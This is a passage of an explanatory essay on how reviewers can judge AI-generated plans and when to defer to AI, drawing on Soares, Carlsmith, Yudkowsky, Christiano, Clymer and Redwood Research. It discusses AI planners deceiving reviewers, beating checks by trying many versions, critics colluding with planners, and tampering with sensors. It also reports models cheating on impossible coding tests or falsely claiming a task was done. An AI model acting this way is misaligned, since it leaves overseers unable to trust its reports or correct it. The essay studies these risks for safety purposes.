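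Soares expects output evaluation to fail for plans this powerful. Suppose the plan is an enormous string of bits that will control the system's machinery, and the reviewers decode it and find instructions for making long strands of DNA. The strands supposedly code for a protein factory, which people could use to build a factory for microscopic machines. The reviewers would struggle to confirm that the DNA does this and nothing else, and making the strands to find out might itself be dangerous.

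His other objection applies even to plans that people can read. He says that a real plan is more like a tree than a story. The system might propose to build a laboratory, run some experiments, think about the results and then design a protein factory. Each step makes sense, but nobody can tell from the plan what the system will do, because that depends on what it discovers. A plan with ten choices, each among three options, allows 3¹⁰ = 59,049 sequences of actions. A reviewer who approves the whole tree is approving the planner's judgement at every branch, as a council does when it appoints an engineer for ten years.

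A reviewer can reduce the number of possibilities to check by requiring the planner to return for approval at each fork. The council can approve a survey of the river bank without approving whatever the engineer proposes afterward. The council then has to review ten decisions instead of 59,049 sequences. This works only if the project can stop safely between stages and there is time to wait. A half-built dam may be more dangerous than no dam, and a committee can't keep up with a planner that makes thousands of decisions a day.

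Soares is also pessimistic about the other two kinds of justification, though least so about understanding a system's thinking. Developers train AI systems instead of designing their minds, and they know little about how the systems reason. He thinks precedent fails because he knows of no act that is powerful enough to end the danger and that people could first rehearse safely. A system able to design microscopic machines could probably tell a rehearsal from the real thing, and would have reason to behave well during the rehearsal.

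His pessimism depends on his stated assumption that early general AI systems will be able to gain a decisive advantage over the rest of the world. He acknowledges that many others expect a slower and smoother transition, and says he can't picture how it would go. If they are right, people could build up a track record for each system on tasks that matter, and precedent would be much better evidence.

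Two of Soares's three kinds of justification are about the planner, so they might seem to confirm that reviewers end up trusting its goals, though "trust" covers very different situations. A council has evidence about what an engineer wants and what she can do if it has studied her methods and watched ten of her schemes go through several floods. It has no such evidence about a stranger it hires because it can't follow the drawings.

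### Why it matters who made the plan

Reviewers usually combine evidence about a plan with evidence about its maker. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls the first approach output-focused evaluation and the second process-focused evaluation. To check whether a string theory textbook is accurate, for example, a reader can try to follow its claims, or can look into the peer review process and the reputations of the professors who wrote it.

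The two kinds of evidence also affect each other. Carlsmith imagines a detective questioning Bob, who gives a detailed and consistent account of where he was on the night of a murder. The detective believes him partly because of the detail and partly because Bob probably couldn't invent such a good story. If Bob were a superintelligence, he could invent one easily, so the same account would be much weaker evidence that he was telling the truth.

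Suppose an innocent person would give such an account 80% of the time and an ordinary liar 10% of the time. Hearing it multiplies the odds that Bob is innocent by eight. But if the alternative is a brilliant liar who would also give it 80% of the time, hearing it doesn't change the odds.

Carlsmith's other example is an employer who checks an employee's code. The check may catch every innocent mistake but miss a bug the employee has hidden on purpose. It can still be good enough if the employer has separate reasons to think the employee isn't hiding anything. People who review a colleague's research usually have such reasons, since they know the colleague is mostly trying to do good work. Carlsmith warns that they may not have them for an AI system, and would then need to inspect its work more thoroughly than a colleague's.

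He suggests two ways to get evidence about the process. Researchers can study how a system behaves on tasks they can check and ask whether that behavior carries over to tasks they can't. For example, they could train it on physics problems of difficulty 1, test it at difficulty 2, and use the result to estimate its reliability at difficulty 3. They can also try to look inside the system. Tools good enough to show what it was trying to do would give them strong evidence about whether it was trying to help, even when they couldn't judge its work.

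A system that wanted to mislead the researchers could make the behavioural evidence unreliable. Yudkowsky argues in item 31 of *AGI Ruin* that a system that understands its situation can choose its visible behaviour to deceive people, even about how clever it is. A planner's record consists of earlier outputs, so it has the same weakness as Bob's alibi. The record is good evidence that the planner is competent, but weaker evidence that it isn't waiting for a more important decision. Carlsmith accepts this and therefore puts special emphasis on detecting and preventing such deception.

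### The two plans again, with a planner who may be opposed

Another version of the flood example shows how much confidence in the planner a reviewer needs. The example and its figures are invented for illustration.

As before, plan A has a 60% chance of working. Plan B has a 95% chance of working on suitable ground and a 20% chance on unsuitable ground, and there is a 10% chance that the ground is suitable. The planner knows whether the ground is suitable, but the council is no longer sure what the planner wants. A friendly planner recommends plan B only if the ground is suitable. An opposed planner wants the centre to flood, so it recommends plan B only if the ground is unsuitable.

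The planner recommends plan B. Let q be the probability, once the council has heard this, that the planner is friendly. Plan B then works with a probability of

0.95 × q + 0.2 × (1 − q)

This is higher than 0.6 only if q is above 0.4 / 0.75, or about 0.533, which means the odds that the planner is friendly must be better than 8 to 7.

Bayes' rule connects these odds to the council's opinion before it heard the recommendation:

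odds after = odds before × P(recommends B, if friendly) / P(recommends B, if opposed)

A friendly planner recommends plan B with probability 0.1 and an opposed one with probability 0.9, so the recommendation divides the odds that the planner is friendly by 9. Those odds must start above 72 to 7 to end above 8 to 7. The council should therefore accept plan B only if its prior probability that the planner was friendly was above 72/79, or about 0.911.

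The requirement is high because a friendly planner would rarely recommend plan B. A council that began 90% sure its planner was friendly would be only 50% sure after hearing the recommendation. Plan B would then have a 0.575 chance of working, so the council should choose plan A.

Now suppose the council can have the documents for plan B checked. The check passes 90% of good plans and 20% of bad ones. If plan B passes, the odds that the planner is friendly are multiplied by 0.9 / 0.2 = 4.5. Together, the recommendation and the pass divide the original odds by 2 instead of 9, so the original odds only need to be above 16 to 7. The threshold falls to 16/23, or about 0.696.

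But an opposed planner may be able to find bad plans that pass the check 90% of the time, as often as good ones do. A pass then leaves the odds unchanged, and the threshold returns to 0.911. The table shows how the threshold depends on the share of an opposed planner's bad plans that pass.

| Bad plans that pass | Effect of a pass on the odds | Prior probability of a friendly planner must exceed |
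|---|---|---|
| 90% | × 1 | 0.911 |
| 50% | × 1.8 | 0.851 |
| 20% | × 4.5 | 0.696 |
| 5% | × 18 | 0.364 |
| 1% | × 90 | 0.103 |

If only 1% of bad plans pass, the council can accept plan B even from a planner it thinks is probably an enemy. If no bad plan could pass, the planner's goals would not matter. A mathematician with a proof checker is nearly in this position. The council has to rely entirely on trust only in the top row, where the check is no better than chance at telling good plans from bad ones.

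Psychologists have studied the same combination of evidence in everyday arguments. Hahn, Harris and Corner note in *Argument Content and Argument Source* (2009) that traditional accounts of argument strength leave out the reliability of the person giving the argument. On a Bayesian account, content and source interact, so a good argument gains more from a reliable source than a weak argument does. They found this interaction in people's judgements of how convincing arguments were.

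The threshold also depends on the stakes. In the flood example, accepting a bad plan B lowers the chance of a dry town by 0.4, while accepting a good one raises it by 0.35, so the harm is 8/7 of the benefit. If the harm were 100 times the benefit, the council would need to be more than 99.5% sure beforehand that the planner was friendly when using the check that passes 20% of bad plans. Even with the check that passes only 1%, the council would need to be about 91% sure.

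This explains part of the disagreement about AI, since both sides can accept the same calculation and put very different figures into it. Yudkowsky and Soares are thinking of plans that could kill everyone, reviewed by people whose checks a superintelligence can defeat. Christiano is thinking of many smaller proposals and checks that usually work.

### Plans that reviewers like too much

An opposed planner can defeat a check without special insight by privately testing many versions of a bad plan. Suppose each version has a 20% chance of passing, independently of the others. If the planner tests ten versions, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.89. This is almost the same as the rate at which good plans pass, so the threshold is back at about 0.911. Real versions of one plan would tend to fail for the same reasons, so the planner would need more attempts. The council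 can make finding a passing version harder by keeping some of its tests secret.

The same thing can happen when nobody wants to deceive the reviewer. In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute study a plan to have AI agents do most of the research on making more powerful AI safe. They argue that even if none of the agents pursues hidden objectives, the plan could lead people to release a dangerous system by mistake.

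They worry mainly about tasks with no clear standard of success, where people's judgement goes wrong in systematic ways. If developers train an agent to produce work that people approve of, training removes the errors people notice, so the remaining errors are concentrated where reviewers are least likely to find them. This happens even if the agent doesn't want it to, just as a firm that kept only the designs councils liked would end up with designs whose faults councils miss.

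Agents may also make mistakes that people wouldn't think to look for. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an agent that writes a test of whether an AI system is scheming and names the file "scheming_test.py". The system could read the name and learn that it is being tested. A human researcher would be unlikely to make this mistake, so a reviewer might not check for it.

People can also reach a wrong conclusion by combining sound results badly. Suppose a council has three reports saying that a flood scheme is safe, and each has a 10% chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, the chance that all three are wrong is 0.1%. If all three rely on the same rainfall record, and that record is the only likely source of error, the chance is 10%. Bowkis and colleagues expect this problem to be worse for AI agents, because copies of the same model share their training and are likely to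 share their mistakes.

They report that two AI models from earlier in 2026 misbehaved on very hard tasks. When a coding task was impossible, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on the tests 45% of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported in 29% of samples that it had finished. These cases show that models that can't complete a task sometimes make it look as if they did. But people caught them, so they aren't examples of the undetected errors that Bowkis and colleagues fear. No one knows how many errors go unnoticed in AI-generated safety research.

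Christiano's remedy, as for security holes, is an AI critic that looks for flaws in other systems' work. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, he argues that the method doesn't depend on the critic wanting to help people, because training rewards it for good objections. In the flood example, a critic that cut the share of bad plans that pass from 20% to 5% would lower the threshold from 0.696 to 0.364.

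Yudkowsky expects very intelligent critics to collude with the planners they are supposed to check. He imagines a system whose hidden goal is to make staples submitting a design for microscopic machines to a checker whose hidden goal is to make paperclips. The designer could commit to sharing the universe with any checker that approved the design. If the checker could verify this commitment, both would gain by deceiving humans.

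Christiano thinks early systems will be too messy to verify each other's commitments by reading code. He also accuses Yudkowsky of switching between the claim that AI systems will cooperate with each other and the claim that the tasks people can check and reward won't work as safeguards. He thinks Yudkowsky's case needs both to be true. Yudkowsky also expects any system capable of a world-changing plan to be very good at manipulating people, but Christiano expects systems to become superhuman at research first, because developers will mainly train them to do research.

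Christiano qualifies his optimism in a footnote. A system might use facts that people don't know to tamper with the sensors they rely on, and they might not recognise the tampering even if they studied the proposed actions for a very long time. Other harmful actions might have no effects that people could understand for many years. He presents these as serious problems for research to solve. In such cases, a reviewer would learn almost nothing from inspecting the plan.

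### Goals are not all that the reviewer trusts

A planner can share the reviewer's goals completely and still recommend a bad plan. The friendly planner misjudged unsuitable ground one time in ten, so the council would be wrong to accept its recommendation of plan B, even though the council would be right to trust its goals.

In a debate about handing safety work over to AI, one participant imagined a kind, well-behaved musician who is put in charge of the economy and makes a terrible mess of it. The musician's kindness could still be real, because running an economy takes skills that a musician's life never tested. The participant added that judging new moral problems well is also a skill, so a system could be nicer than any person in familiar situations and still judge unfamiliar ones badly.

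Good goals don't guarantee honesty either. A doctor who wants a patient to recover may exaggerate the danger of refusing an operation because she thinks the patient would otherwise make a bad choice. If she is right about the operation, the patient benefits, but he has lost the chance to weigh the actual risks and may base other decisions on the exaggerated one. A reviewer who wants to check a plan, not just benefit from it, also needs the planner to be truthful.

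The goals must also cover side effects, such as the loss of the farm in the flood example. Rob Bensinger takes this point much further in MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023). He considers a plan drawn at random, weighted by length, from all the plans that anyone could write down. We know only that it would achieve some extremely ambitious goal, such as creating fast-running copies of human brains in software. Bensinger thinks carrying it out would very probably kill everyone. Most plans that achieve something so difficult would work better if they also gathered resources and removed possible threats, and people are both resources and possible threats.

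On this view, the danger lies in the plan, and the planner need not be hostile or self-aware. A simple search program with no wishes of its own could output a deadly plan. Asking whether the reviewer trusts the planner's goals would then make little sense. The reviewer would need to trust whatever process chose this plan over the others that would also reach the target.

Nobody can draw plans at random in this way, so Bensinger's claim is a judgement about what most successful plans would contain. It is more plausible for goals that require enormous resources than for a town's flood defences. He also has to argue that AI systems' plans will resemble random ones more than human ones, and he believes that current training methods are leading that way. Christiano is less sure that training shapes goals so poorly. He compares training to animal breeding, and suggests that people bred for friendliness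 would probably be friendly, at least within the present range of human abilities. If training limits a system to considering plans that people find acceptable, the average successful plan is a poor guide to the plan a reviewer will see.

### Trusting by degrees

Some researchers expect people to come to depend on AI systems' judgement over time rather than through a single act of trust. In 2025 the AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer described how a developer might "pass the buck" to AI, meaning that AI agents do most of the research on AI software and human oversight no longer makes much difference to safety. Clymer expects people's influence to shrink gradually, and they may lose it before they formally give it up.

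He imagines a researcher who must press a button to approve the work of AI agents that complete 10,000 four-hour tasks every day. In an eight-hour working day, the researcher would have less than three seconds for each task, so the approval would be a rubber stamp. The researcher would keep formal authority, but the agents would have the real authority.

Clymer asks whether handing over to AI agents would be safer than keeping people in charge, without requiring it to be completely safe. Human overseers also make mistakes, leak secrets and ignore alarms. He looks for evidence that the agents are at least as capable as the people they replace, and that they will keep behaving as well as they did in tests. Shared goals are only one reason they might. Developers could also have agents monitor each other, so that misbehaviour would require difficult coordination, or give them incentives to behave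 well.

Clymer suggests moving in small steps from systems people can judge to systems they can't. A developer might build an AI system that faithfully imitates an expert doing three months of work. Copies of that system would then help build and check one that imitates six months of work, and so on up to decades. Each system would have to judge only a slightly more capable successor.

Yudkowsky objected in the comments that people can't start this process if they can't tell good arguments about alignment from bad ones. He imagined a foundation that holds an essay contest on what it is getting wrong, with judges who always pick an essay that reassures them. If the foundation trained an AI system on the judges' decisions, the system would learn to reassure them too. He compared Clymer's chain to people with an IQ of 60 controlling people with an IQ of 80, who control people with an IQ of 100,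 and so on up to 140.

Clymer agreed that training a system to say what people want to hear would fail. He wanted instead to train it to improve its opinions as careful people do when they have more time and evidence. He also replaced "controlling" with "creating" in Yudkowsky's comparison, because people at the bottom of the chain could not restrain the systems at the top. They would have to trust that each system had built a trustworthy successor.

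How well this works depends on whether errors build up. If each step had a 99% chance of preserving the original goals, the goals would survive ten steps about 90% of the time. With a 90% chance per step, they would survive only about 35% of the time. Clymer hopes that the systems will notice and correct small errors, so that their goals return to where they started, but he says he doesn't know whether they will.

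Another commenter asked Clymer what developers should do if they catch an early system deceiving them, since training it to stop might only teach it to hide the deception better, and they might not be able to tell the difference. Clymer suggested training against one detection method and using another to check whether the training had worked, and agreed that this would be tricky. He regards preventing such deception in the early systems as the main problem to solve. The first step of his proposal therefore relies on knowledge of a planner's goals that Yudkowsky thinks people don't have.

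Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to use untrusted AI systems safely, describes a spectrum of reliance on AI in *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* At one end, people treat an AI system as a possible enemy and restrict it so that it couldn't do serious harm even if it were one. At the other, they rely on it for everything and would be in trouble if it had the wrong goals. In between, they can defer to it on some tasks while doing others themselves or keeping strict controls on them. Redwood expects this task-by-task deference to matter well before anyone defers completely.

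A council can do the same with an engineer. It can let her choose the pumps, since it will soon notice a bad one and can easily replace it. It can require an independent calculation for the wall, and decide for itself how much to pay a farmer whose land will flood. These decisions need different amounts of trust because they differ in their stakes and in how likely the council is to catch a mistake. The division works only if the tasks are separate enough. If the engineer's choice of pumps determines which farm will flood, the council has given her more control than it meant to.

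Redwood Research also says that a system can be free of hidden objectives and still be unfit to take over. It would need good judgement on questions with poor or missing feedback, and would have to try as hard on work nobody can check as on work people can check. Redwood Research proposes roughly the standard of the best human experts. It recommends deferring to systems only slightly more capable than the task requires, because more capable ones are harder to oversee and more likely to be scheming. It wants people to keep control of long-term decisions about values, such as how the world should be governed.

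The hope is that such systems would improve their successors' goals and judgement, so the first ones wouldn't have to be perfect. Redwood Research calls the starting points from which this would work the "Basin of Good Deference". It tentatively estimates a more than 90% chance that AI systems would manage the risks if they started well inside the basin and had about a month's lead over outside dangers. But the estimate doesn't include the chance of failing to reach the basin, and Redwood is unsure how easy it is to reach or whether it exists.

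Redwood Research would much prefer people to have more time to prepare. Its advice is mainly for developers in a hurry, who it says should defer only when their best guess is that deferring is better than the alternatives. The alternatives get worse as time runs out, so deferring may become the better choice while it is still extremely risky. Similarly, a council expecting a flood tomorrow might reasonably accept a plan from an engineer it would never have hired if it had months to prepare.
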